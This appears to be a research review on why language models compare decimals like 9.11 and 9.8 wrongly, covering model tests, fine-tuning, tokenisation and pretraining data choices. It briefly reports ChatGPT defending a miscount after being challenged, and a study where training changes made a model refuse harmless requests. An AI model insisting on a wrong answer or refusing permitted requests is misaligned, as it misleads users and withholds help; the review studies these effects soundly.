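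Researchers should also rewrite labels where they can, instead of deleting whole pages. Writing a verse label as "chapter nine, verse eleven" keeps the religious prose but removes the dotted or colon-separated format. Rewriting matters most for software pages, because Ruis and colleagues found that code was unusually influential in mathematical reasoning, both for and against the model's answers. Deleting every page with a version number could therefore make a model worse at arithmetic for reasons unrelated to labels. A general arithmetic test would reveal this problem, but a comparison with random removal would not.

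The filter should also be checked. *Nothing from Something* (2026) removed texts about numbers from a pretraining corpus and, as a control, cut the original corpus to the same size. The model trained on the filtered text was much worse at predicting arithmetic, as expected if the filter worked. Similarly, the model trained without verse citations should be worse at predicting them. If it isn't, the filter missed too many citations.

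Two training runs on the same data can also differ by chance. Dai and colleagues compared five pairs of models. If removing data had no effect, all five differences would favour the predicted direction only one time in 32. Researchers should also choose their attribution method before seeing the results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that they could otherwise pick whichever method supports the claim they prefer.

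The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Dai and colleagues trained 270 small models in about 5,700 hours of processor time, but models of that size might not be able to compare decimals at all. Repeating OLMo 2's full pretraining several times would take vastly more processor time.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a design that needs less compute. The researchers started from a saved copy of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and repeated only the last 50 billion tokens of its training, with chosen documents swapped in. The official model served as the control, so they needed to train only one new model. Researchers could use the same set-up to replace release notes and verse citations with other text, or to add more of them. A change in the error rate would be good evidence that such text affects the error. But if removing it made no difference,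 that might be because the model had already learned the labels from the previous 4 trillion tokens.

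## Do current models still make the mistake, and what repairs it after pretraining?

Leading models now almost always answer correctly when asked plainly whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger. The last well-documented failure by a new flagship model dates from August 2025, and most of the wrong answers in later polls came from older or smaller models. Written reasoning and extra training on numbers both seem to help, but it is much less clear whether they stop models from reading the numbers as labels or just make them read the numbers as decimals more often.

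### GPT-5 and 5.9 = x + 5.11

The day after OpenAI launched GPT-5, the technology site VentureBeat reported that the system had failed to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11 (the answer is 0.79). The name GPT-5 covered several models, and ChatGPT used a router to select whether to answer a question directly or reason in writing first. Many users complained that the router seemed to default to answering directly.

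In *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user tried the equation 50 times on each of four versions of GPT-5. The chat version, which does not reason before answering, was right 4 times. With reasoning set to minimal, the full GPT-5 was right 47 times and the smaller mini and nano versions were each right all 50 times, so the errors were evidently not due to model size.

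Reasoning may not explain the whole gap either, because the minimal setting allows very little of it. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 to give only the answer to additions and subtractions, and at the minimal setting it produced about 21 tokens per problem, which leaves almost no room for intermediate steps. The forum user's prompt may have allowed visible steps, so the two tests aren't quite comparable. Still, some of the difference probably comes from how OpenAI trained the chat version.

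The chat version was also sensitive to layout. It answered correctly about 45% of the time when the prompt was on one line, but only about 10% when the same text ran over three lines. Another user found that it got 5.9 − 5.11 wrong and 5.90 − 5.11 right.

*GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem*, a post from the United Nations University, describes a test of GPT-5 inside Microsoft 365 on 10.9 = x + 10.11. In one mode it answered −0.21. A model that read 10.9 as 10.09 would have answered −0.02. Subtracting 10.90 from 10.11 in columns gives 0.21 if the borrow is forgotten. The hundredths give 1 − 0 = 1, and the tenths give 11 − 9 = 2 after borrowing from the units, but the units are never reduced.

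The digits are therefore consistent with aligning the decimals correctly, but the minus sign is consistent with wrongly treating 10.11 as the larger number. This mismatch may arise because the model has to write the minus sign before any of the digits. It suggests that the model could handle decimals but had already ordered the numbers wrongly, though it doesn't show whether verse numbers, version numbers or a rule for whole numbers caused that.

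### Results on newer models

In Opper's poll of AI models, 41 of 48 votes went to 9.9, the right answer, including those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The seven wrong votes came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 Nano, GLM 4.7 Flash and Mistral Small. Claude 3 Haiku added that 9.11 was greater by 0.21, the same odd difference as in the UNU test. Mistral Small appears in the poll twice and voted once for each number, so a single vote is weak evidence about any one model.

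Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, a smaller poll, covers some later models. These are the main results since GPT-5:

| Model | When | Question and setting | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, chat version | after the August 2025 launch | 5.9 = x + 5.11, no reasoning first | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | after the August 2025 launch | same equation, minimal reasoning | 47 of 50 |
| GPT-5 mini and nano | after the August 2025 launch | same equation, minimal reasoning | 50 of 50 each |
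| Old and new models, up to GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 9.11 or 9.9, with an explanation | 41 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3 and one other | 2026 | "Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?", with an explanation | 4 of 4 |

Kreitner and colleagues ran a much larger test, though on slightly older models. They gave eight models 500 lists of two to five numbers and asked for the largest or smallest. Even with reasoning off or at its minimum, every model scored between 95.8% and 100%. Many lists contained numbers that began with the same digits, so some probably posed the same difficulty as 9.8 and 9.11, but the researchers give no separate score for those lists.

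Nobody seems to have published a test of this exact question on the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. They probably wouldn't fail it often. Pairs like 14.6 and 14.12 would make a better test, because developers may have trained models on the famous pair.

The error was never a good measure of mathematical ability. By September 2026, models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part.

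The error does affect reliability. If a model gets 94% of such subtractions right, as GPT-5 did on the forum, and its mistakes are independent, it has only a 29% chance of getting 20 in a row right (0.94²⁰). *AI-rithmetic* found a similar pattern in long additions, where a model that errs on each borderline carry with probability *p* gets a sum with *n* such carries right with a probability of roughly (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

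Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures this kind of consistency by asking models easy questions repeatedly. The best model scored 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Models still make other simple mistakes. In September 2026, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) described a video in which ChatGPT miscounted the *e*s in a word and then defended its answer.

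### Why writing 5.90 helps

A model that reasons in writing can write 5.9 as 5.90 and then use that version when comparing it with 5.11. As with Sixth Tone's 13.80, the extra zero makes 5.90 the larger number whether the two are treated as decimals or as labels, so it helps even a model that still treats the numbers as labels.

This is a reason to doubt part of Ni's account, which holds that reasoning supplies working memory for calculation but can't change how the model represents the numbers it was given. That is true of the tokens in the question, but the model can write an equivalent number with different tokens and use that instead. *Number Cookbook* offers some indirect support for this, since models were better at comparing whole numbers of equal length, even when the numbers shared their first digits and looked harder to tell apart.

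Written reasoning helps only if the model takes a useful step. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) shows a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model comparing 8.11 and 8.9. The model rewrote 0.9 as 0.90 and answered correctly. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) shows a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, comparing 9.11 and 9.8. It reasoned that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8, and answered incorrectly.

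Adding zeros so that both numbers have the same number of decimal places doesn't always prevent the mistake. In Opper's poll, GLM 4.7 Flash wrote the numbers as 9.110 and 9.900, then stated that both had a 1 in the tenths place and chose 9.11. In one answer, Mistral Small first concluded that 9.9 was larger, then reversed itself. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, particularly if it chose the answer first, but they do show that a model can write a correct step and still choose the wrong number.

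Ni compared Gemini 3 at its minimal and high reasoning settings. On numbers longer than the ordinary test range, the high setting raised accuracy by about 29 percentage points on calculation and 9 points on tasks such as comparing numbers and converting formats. On numbers within the ordinary range, it lowered overall accuracy from 92.5% to 86.4%. It also used 21 times as many tokens. For a question as simple as comparing 9.8 with 9.11, a short rewrite probably helps more than long reasoning.

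Running code can also avoid the mistake. In the other Microsoft 365 mode that UNU tried, GPT-5 wrote and ran a short Python program, which returned 0.79. Python treats 10.11 as a decimal in a calculation, so the model can then go wrong only by setting up the wrong problem or not using the tool.

### What o1 did and didn't fix

OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, allowed an early test of whether training a model to reason removes the influence of common text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested a preview version of o1 on some of the tasks where they had earlier found that GPT-4 favoured likely answers (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024).

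Earlier models did much worse on rare versions of a task, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. o1 made large gains and did about equally well on the common and rare versions in the original tests, but the difference came back when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

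It was also still sensitive to how likely the answer was. Its accuracy at decoding shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. It sometimes also used more on rare tasks, even when its accuracy barely changed. On acronyms, for example, it scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, but used far more tokens on the latter.

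Measuring token counts as well as accuracy would be a useful test for newer models. A model may always correctly pick 9.8 as the larger number and still need more reasoning tokens to compare it with 9.11 than with 9.67, which looks less like a verse or a date. The o1 study doesn't seem to have been repeated on newer reasoning models, so its results shouldn't be taken as a description of models in 2026.

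### Training on more numbers

The most direct repair is to train a finished model on many examples of the skill. *Number Cookbook* fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of all its number tasks, with 100,000 examples for each combination of task and number length. It used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. After 800 training steps, the model matched or beat GPT-4o at finding the larger number, adding decimals and dividing. It improved little on some other tasks, such as picking out individual digits.

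The researchers also trained the same model to follow written rules step by step. This version was 100% accurate on six-digit decimal additions, compared with 79% for the version trained to answer directly. But it took about 17 times as long per answer, and many longer problems did not fit within its 2,000-token limit.

These gains carried over to new numbers, since the test questions did not appear in the training data. But they don't show that the 9.11 error is fixed, because a model could do very well on both comparison tests and still compare 9.8 and 9.11 incorrectly. In one test, the numbers are random and seldom have the same whole part. In the harder test, they have equal lengths, so the decimal reading and the label reading normally agree. Ni adds that this kind of fine-tuning works best on the formats in the training examples.

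The fine-tuning by Yuchi and colleagues, with or without a probe, leaves the same question open, since they trained on comparisons between different notations.

### Giving each number one token

Kreitner and colleagues propose a more radical change, called BitTokens. Instead of splitting 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", the model receives one number token that carries the value in the binary format computers use for decimals:

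value = (−1)^sign × (1 + fraction) × 2^exponent

In floating-point form, 9.8 is 1.225 × 2³ and 9.11 is 1.13875 × 2³. The signs and exponents match, so 9.8 is larger because its fraction, 0.225, is larger than 0.13875. In binary, the fractions begin 0.0011 and 0.0010, so they first differ at the fourth bit. This encoding has no separate 11 for the model to compare with 8.

The researchers trained models with 117 million parameters from scratch on number tasks and web text. Models using BitTokens found the largest or smallest number in a list 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.1% for models using ordinary tokens. The gain was much larger in arithmetic. On division, models using BitTokens gave exactly the right answer 98% of the time, compared with 51% for single-digit tokens and 38% for ordinary multi-digit tokens. The researchers haven't shown that these gains carry over to large models,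 and the method isn't really a repair after pretraining, because a finished model has never learned to read such tokens.

The method also mishandles labels. The program that finds numbers in the text treats any digits around a dot as a decimal, so it would also convert the 9.11 in a software version. Versions 9.1 and 9.10 would become the same token, because they are equal as decimals. Kreitner and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would need a reliable way to identify numbers in different notations. Such a system would still face the original difficulty of deciding from context whether 9.11 is a quantity or a label.

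### Hiding the misleading words

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) presents a method meant to stop familiar associations from affecting logic. The method uses GPT-4o-mini to find the events or concepts in a question and replace them with placeholders, which become random capital letters. Gui and Ji then fine-tune a model on the rewritten questions and rewrite every new question the same way. Because the letters change from one example to the next, the model can't learn to associate a particular letter with a particular answer.

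They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, using yes-or-no questions about logic and about cause and effect. Some of the questions fit common sense, while others had swapped terms that made the statements unlikely. These are the results on the logic questions for models trained to write out their reasoning:

| Training | Fits common sense | Goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary examples | 99.5% | 70.8% |
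| 100 rewritten examples | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| 90% of the data, ordinary | 100% | 74.0% |
| 90% of the data, rewritten | 99.5% | 93.0% |

More ordinary training barely helped on questions that went against common sense, probably because common-sense associations still worked on the training questions. Rewriting helped a lot, and with the larger dataset it barely reduced accuracy on other questions. Gui and Ji say that accuracy on common-sense questions never dropped by more than 3%, but with 100 examples it dropped by 12 percentage points. Having the model write out its reasoning, without extra training, also helped where common sense was misleading, raising GPT-4o's accuracy from 67% to about 80%.

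The method generalised to unfamiliar terms, but it doesn't transfer easily to comparing 9.11 with 9.8. Replacing the numbers with A and B would remove the values needed for the comparison, so the rewriting would have to hide the label format but keep the values. Writing 9.8 as 9.80, or as "nine and eighty hundredths", does roughly that.

### Removed or outvoted?

A repair could stop the label reading from affecting decimal questions, or it could leave that influence in place and strengthen the decimal reading until it outweighs the label reading. Fine-tuning could do either. BitTokens come closest to the first approach, because they hide the separate digits from the model. Adding zeros or placeholder letters changes the question without changing the model.

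Some signs point to outvoting. 16x Eval, which published Zhu Liang's post, says newer models generally get the question right by treating it as a math question. That would also explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 9.9 when Zhu Liang asked about versions. In Opper's poll, Llama 4 Scout wrote that 9.11 seems larger at first glance because 11 is greater than 9, then rewrote 9.9 as 9.90 and chose correctly.

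UNU found that context could also make a model replace a right answer with a wrong one. GPT-5 first solved 10.9 = x + 10.11 correctly. The tester then switched to GPT-4o in the same conversation, and it answered −0.21. When the tester switched back to GPT-5, it gave −0.21 as well. This may have nothing to do with labels, because GPT-5 could have copied the previous answer. Repeating the test with a wrong answer to an ordinary multiplication would help to show whether it did.

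The distinction matters because a reading that has only been made less likely can become likely again in a different context. Suppose a repaired model gives 9.8 a probability of 99% on the plain question. If the surrounding text contains a cue that is 20 times more likely to appear with labels than with quantities, the odds fall from 99:1 to 99:20, and the probability falls to 83%. A second, independent cue of the same strength lowers it to about 20%. A model might therefore pass every test of the plain question and still fail on a measurement in release notes.

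Llama 3.1 8B would be a good model for finding out, because *Number Cookbook* has a recipe for fine-tuning it and Transluce has already identified Bible-verse neurons in its chatbot version. Researchers could fine-tune that version on decimals, then measure the gap in log probability between the right and wrong answers:

| Test after fine-tuning | If labels no longer affect decimals | If the decimal reading outvotes them |
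|---|---|---|
| Put release notes before a decimal question | little change in the gap | the gap shrinks |
| Switch off the Bible-verse neurons | little change in the gap | the gap widens |

They would need the usual controls, an equally long passage about something else and pairs like 9.1 and 9.12. Fine-tuning may also change what the neurons do, so identifying them again afterwards would be sensible.

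A good repair should leave the model able to compare versions, and *SemVerBench* (2026) could help check this. It tests whether models understand rules about which software releases a program accepts. In npm, a tool for installing JavaScript packages, ">1.2" means version 1.3.0 or later, because 1.2 stands for every release in the 1.2 series. All six models tested got 80% of the npm questions about this kind of rule right, so there is room for scores to fall. If a model improved on decimals after fine-tuning but did worse on these questions, the training would have taught it to misread versions as decimals instead of decimals as versions.

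## Could better data selection prevent it?

Better data selection might prevent the error, but nobody appears to have tried it. Researchers have removed duplicates from pretraining text, changed its balance of genres, labelled it by source and rewritten it in other formats. They judged the results by general benchmarks or unrelated behaviours, so the effect of these methods on the 9.11 error can only be inferred. Adding examples that show when 9.11 is a decimal and when it is a verse or version number looks more promising than removing scripture or release notes, mainly because models need to handle both uses.

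| Method | What it changes in the genre explanation | What researchers have tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | how common a genre is | benchmark scores |
| Changing the mix of genres | how common a genre is | benchmark scores |
| Labelling text by source | how well the model tells genres apart | benchmark scores, artificial grammars |
| Rewriting text | how often labels look like decimals | prediction of ordinary text, refusals by chatbots |
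| Adding contrast examples | whether the resemblance changes the answer | false denials by one chatbot |

### How common are the suspected genres?

In the 200-billion-token web corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted, pages about religion make up 4.8% of the tokens and news articles 9.0%. Documentation, which includes README files and source code, makes up 0.6%. These shares don't reliably show how many labels the corpus contains. Many religious pages never cite a verse, while novels and personal blogs sometimes do, and release notes can also appear as company news.

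Developers can raise these shares unintentionally. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used filter that keeps pages a classifier rates as educational, increased religion to 8.1% of the tokens and documentation to 1.6%.

Nobody seems to have published a count of verse citations, version numbers or dates written like 9.11. The best example to follow is *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), in which Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues built tools to count and search the contents of ten large corpora. They used text patterns to find email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, then checked 100 random matches of each kind by hand. In most corpora, over 90% of the email matches were correct. IP addresses are also numbers separated by dots, and only 30% to 56% of those matches were correct in every corpus that had any, so dotted numbers are evidently hard to classify by shape alone.

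A count for the 9.11 error could work like this:

1. Search a public corpus, preferably OLMo 2's, for pairs of short numbers joined by a dot or a colon.
2. Label 1,000 random matches by hand as quantities, verses, versions, dates, section numbers or something else, such as clock times.
3. Train a small classifier on a larger set of machine-labelled matches and test it against the hand labels.
4. Count separately the sentences that compare two such pairs, particularly pairs on which the decimal and label readings disagree.

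With 1,000 random labels, the estimated share of each type should be within about three percentage points of the true one. For the classifier's results, the correction is

true number ≈ matches × precision / recall

where precision is the share of matches that are correct and recall is the share of real cases that the classifier finds. If it reports 10 million verse citations with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.8, the real number is about 6.25 million. The count should also include each document as many times as the model sees it in training.

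### Removing duplicates

Repetition can make a genre far more common than its number of distinct documents suggests. Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open corpus, had at least one exact copy. In the Pile, 139 million of 211 million documents belonged to 65 million groups of identical texts, partly because its makers deliberately repeated some sources. Keeping one document from each group would remove about 35% of the Pile's documents.

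Most developers already remove duplicates. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an openly documented model, describes a first pass that eliminated about 17% of documents as exact copies and left 40 billion. To find near-copies, developers usually break each document into short overlapping word sequences and compare the sets:

similarity = sequences in both documents / sequences in either

MinHash estimates how much two documents overlap from a short fingerprint of each, which avoids comparing every pair in full. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current version that uses MinHash to find candidate pairs, then counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one document into the other. The developers accept that this sometimes removes a document it shouldn't.

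The method would affect release notes and scripture differently. Two 200-word release notes that are identical except for one mention of the version number share 191 of 201 five-word sequences, a similarity of 0.95, so the developer would probably discard one. Two 500-word sermons that quote the same 30-word verse but are otherwise different share only 26 of 966, or 0.03, so both stay. Removing duplicates therefore reduces the number of whole copies of the Bible but leaves most quotations from it.

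Some developers also remove repeated passages within documents. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists quoted text, website templates and segments repeated across versions among the targets. This would remove more scripture, but developers usually split large corpora into parts and search each separately, so copies in different parts can survive. Paraphrases also survive. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that, as models become more capable, documents with the same meaning have increasingly similar effects on training, even when their wording differs. A thousand differently worded pages that put version 9.11 after 9.8 may therefore all affect a large model's training in much the same way.

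Removing duplicates might not push a model towards the decimal reading. Online shops also use templates, and their pages are full of prices. Product pages make up 11.5% of Wettig and colleagues' corpus, so thinning out near-copies could remove more decimals than labels.

The general benefits of deduplication also vary by language. *FineWeb2* (2025) found large differences when it compared models trained on 350 billion tokens of data from before and after deduplication. Its developers then repeated some documents based on how many copies they had found, which helped even in languages where deduplication had done little. Repeating documents this way could restore copies of popular scripture that deduplication had removed.

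### Changing the mix of genres

A more direct approach is to choose how much of each genre the model sees. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models (50 million parameters each) on different random mixtures of topics or formats. They fitted a formula to predict performance from the mixture, used it to search for the best mixture, and trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on the result. Its average score on nine benchmarks rose from 51.6% to 54.6%. Adding the FineWeb-Edu filter raised it to 56.2%.

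The small models took about 360 hours of processor time for each set of categories, and each larger run took 183 hours. That is little computation compared with pretraining a commercial model, but it is uncertain how well the best mixture for small models works for large ones.

The best mixture depends heavily on the target. The method called for 1.7 times as much documentation when the target was MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, but about a tenth as much when the target was both MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Religion fell to 3.2% of the tokens in the second mixture. None of the nine benchmarks tests whether a model can compare decimals, so these choices are not evidence about the 9.11 error.

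A developer could target this error directly by searching for the data mixture that gives the correct answer, 9.8, the highest probability. But models with 50 million parameters may not be able to compare decimals at all, so the search would also need to include pairs like 9.1 and 9.12 and questions about version numbers.

Halving the amount of religious text would remove theology, history and advice along with the citations, and according to the mixture formula, it would reduce the error much less than a clear cue in the prompt. Wettig and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 used a classifier to reduce over-represented kinds of web text. Llama 3.1 still made the error, but this is weak evidence against data selection unless the classifier covered text with numbered labels.

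### Telling the model where text came from

Developers can label text instead of removing it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the address of the source website before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. They trained the model to predict the document but not the address. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched an ordinary one trained on 240 billion. Most web corpora already include the addresses, so adding them to the documents takes negligible extra work.

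The final stretch of training without addresses is essential. When Gao and colleagues kept the addresses until the end and tested the model without them, it scored 28.8% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 42.7% for ordinary training. Scrambled addresses also worked, which suggests that labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

For the 9.11 error, the hope is that the model would associate reading the number as a label, such as a version or verse number, with the websites where that reading belongs. But a website's address is an imprecise guide, because a page of release notes may give a version number in one line and a file size in the next, and a personal blog may contain both verses and prices.

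Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and could not reproduce Gao and colleagues' result with the same procedure. When they mixed labelled and unlabelled text throughout training, full web addresses helped only if the test prompt included five worked examples. Without examples, the average score was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for ordinary training. Topic and format labels, which are closest to genre, did not help in either case.

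Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond URLs* that more specific labels work better. They had a language model describe each document's topic and format in free text instead of choosing from 24 categories. A model trained with these descriptions matched the ordinary model's score with 20% fewer tokens. A label such as "software release notes" might therefore help where "documentation" does not, but producing such labels means paying to run a language model on every page.

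The most worrying result for this method comes from Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They created artificial text from 32 grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules, and trained models with labels that revealed some or all of the choices. They then gave each model the start of a sequence, without labels, and checked whether it could finish it grammatically:

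| Choices revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

Models trained with detailed labels performed very badly on short prompts. Higuchi and colleagues also found that the internal activity of these models contained almost no information about the grammar until the prompt grew longer. The grammar corresponds to the genre in the mixture formula. Because the labels supplied it during training, the models got less practice at working it out from a few words. The question about 9.8 and 9.11 is also short and gives few clues to its genre. The grammars are much simpler than real text, and half the training sequences had no labels, so a real model might do better or worse. Still, source labels could make the standard case of the error more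 common.

Labels may be more useful when the developer can supply one with the question. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi describe a way to exaggerate a label's effect:

adjusted score = score without label + *γ* × (score with label − score without label)

Suppose 9.8 scores 0.2 below 9.11 without a label and 0.8 above it with a mathematics label. The label alone raises the probability of 9.8 from 45% to 69%. With *γ* = 1.5, the value used for steering, the gap grows to 1.3 and the probability to 79%. But to add the label, someone must already know that the question is about mathematics, and a user who knows this can write 9.80 instead.

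### Rewriting text in other formats

Many developers now use language models to rewrite web pages before training on them. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares eight existing kinds of rewriting instructions with four structured formats: mathematics problems, question-and-answer pages, tables and tutorials. The rewriting is meant to make the text more useful for training, not to separate labels from decimals.

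Rewriting web text into other formats could even add numbered labels such as 9.8 and 9.11. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) classified the lines of 6,000 documents in each format and found that lists made up 14% of lines in the original web text, 33% in question-and-answer pages and 45% in tutorials. If some of the lists and headings are numbered this way, rewriting supplies more text in which 9.11 comes after 9.8. Mathematics problems would presumably add decimals, but the study did not count decimals or numbered labels.

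The choice of format had little effect on how well models predicted ordinary text. Training on only tables or only tutorials gave slightly better predictions than leaving that format out, while training on only question-and-answer pages gave worse ones. These small differences come from one training run per combination. A model that predicts text well on average can also still make many errors on a rare kind of question.

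A narrower rewrite would suit the 9.11 error better. Developers could find sentences that contain numbered labels and write "v9.11" for a version, "Matthew 9:11" for a verse and "11 September" for a date. This would take much less compute than having a language model rewrite every page, because a pattern search can find the sentences. But developers should leave some labels unchanged, because users will still type "9.11" when they mean a version.

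### Deleting or rewriting influential examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues compared deletion and rewriting on the same training examples. They used fine-tuning data for four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and studied how the models learn to decline questions that have no known answer. They used influence functions to pick the 2.5% of examples predicted to encourage this behaviour most and the 2.5% predicted to discourage it most. They then tried deleting these examples, doubling their weight, and replacing the responses while keeping the instructions, retraining the model each time.

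Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak, erratic effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing the examples' responses changed the behaviour strongly in whichever direction the researchers chose, and had a larger effect than replacing the same number of randomly chosen responses.

They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. In this table, the influential examples are those that should most encourage refusal. Higher scores are better on both tests, and a low score on the second means that the model also refuses harmless requests:

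| Change to the examples | Harmful requests: influential / random | Harmless requests: influential / random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Deleted | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.47 / 0.60 |
| Given double weight | 0.82 / 0.85 | 0.54 / 0.52 |
| Rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.25 / 0.50 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.42 / 0.63 | 0.25 / 0.44 |

Rewriting the influential examples to encourage refusal barely improved the first score and halved the second. A similar repair for the 9.11 error could easily make the model treat version numbers as decimals. Choosing influential examples also mattered less on some tests. On another set of harmful requests, rewriting them to discourage refusal lowered the score to 0.33, and rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.35.

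Deletion unsurprisingly did little, since the remaining 97.5% of the data could teach the same behaviour. Numbered labels are at least as redundant. But the success of rewriting doesn't transfer neatly to scripture. Luo and colleagues could reverse what an example taught by replacing an answer with a refusal. To reverse what a Bible citation teaches, a developer would have to write that verse 11 comes before verse 8, which is false. Writing the verse number in words only stops the citation from teaching the verse order, so its effect might be closer to that of deletion.

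Luo and colleagues also tried selecting examples by how strongly they matched the model's internal signal for unanswerable questions. Rewriting these examples to encourage the model to decline to answer had little effect, probably because many of the responses already did so. Similarly, the pages that most strongly activate Bible neurons may not be the best ones to edit.

In the position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (November 2026), which contains no new experiments, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues argue that a ranking of documents by influence score is useful only for the training run that produced it. They recommend using the ranking to find a property that makes documents helpful or harmful, then testing that property on new data. A document that shaped a skill early on may also add nothing once the model has learned that skill, so past influence isn't enough to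 decide what to train the model on next.

In a 2025 study of toxic text by Coalson and colleagues, removing the most influential 10% of documents from a small model's training data reduced its toxic output by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by a third but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers then trained the model against the 2% of individual tokens most closely linked to toxicity. This reduced toxic output by a factor of four to ten and kept the model's fluency within the usual range.

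For numbered labels, a developer could apply the same idea by leaving the text intact and letting the model read "9.11" in a citation without training it to predict those tokens. The model would still learn from the surrounding prose, but it would probably get worse at citing chapter and verse numbers.

Matlin and colleagues also require that a property found through influence scores beat data selection methods that need less compute. Both must have the same total compute budget, including the compute used to find the property. Here the simpler method is a pattern search for dotted labels, which takes one pass through the corpus. Influence scores would have to identify text that the search misses, such as contract clauses or episode lists that teach the same ordering.

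### Same numbers, different answers

Contrast examples put the same pair of numbers in contexts that require different answers. One text might state that a 9.8 kg parcel is heavier than a 9.11 kg parcel, and another that version 9.11 is newer than version 9.8. The model still learns both readings and forms features for verses and versions, but it has to use the context to select the reading that applies.

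Ordinary text gives a model little reason to use the context around a dotted pair, because treating every such pair as a label can be right nearly all the time. In a balanced set of contrast examples, that shortcut fails half the time, so training on them pushes the model strongly towards using the context.

No study of the 9.11 error seems to have used such examples. The closest evidence comes from Murray and colleagues, who reduced false denials in Tülu 3 by adding true statements in the misleading question format. They did this during post-training, and the model had to judge facts rather than compare numbers.

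*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) turns multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones without changing their meaning or conditions, so the model learns that the answer stays the same across formats. This looks similar to training on contrast examples but teaches almost the opposite, because contrast examples have to teach the model that the same numbers lead to different answers in different contexts.

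However, if every example mentions kilograms or software, the model may learn to rely on those words and still fail when asked only whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. The set should therefore include bare questions that differ in a single word, where the answer is 9.8 for "bigger" and 9.11 for "newer". It also needs varied wording, since models can learn a template instead, and pairs like 9.1 and 9.12, where the longer number is bigger, so that the model can't succeed by always choosing the shorter one.

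A simple program could generate a million of these examples at almost no cost. At 40 tokens each, they would make up 0.001% of a 4-trillion-token corpus. That may be too few, since Bordt and Pawelczyk's mathematics problems made up 0.09% of the data, and Gu and colleagues found that models learn almost nothing from data below a threshold share. Developers could concentrate the examples near the end of pretraining, where a small trial would also take the least compute.

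### The case against removal

Removing scripture, release notes and dates would take away true and useful text. People ask chatbots to cite verses, compare software versions and put dates in order, and reading the numbers as labels is correct for all of these tasks. The text may also support skills unrelated to labels. For example, repetitive formats such as LaTeX and XML helped build the copying circuits that Chen and colleagues traced.

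Deleted text also has to be replaced. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) describes the supply of high-quality public text as exhausted, so developers already train on some documents more than once. Matlin and colleagues cite experiments on models with up to 9 billion parameters in which unfiltered web text eventually gave better results than filtered text, because the filtered set was so small that the models had to train on it repeatedly. Removing every page with a numbered label would discard a very large amount of text to fix one small mistake, which leading models now rarely make on the plain question.

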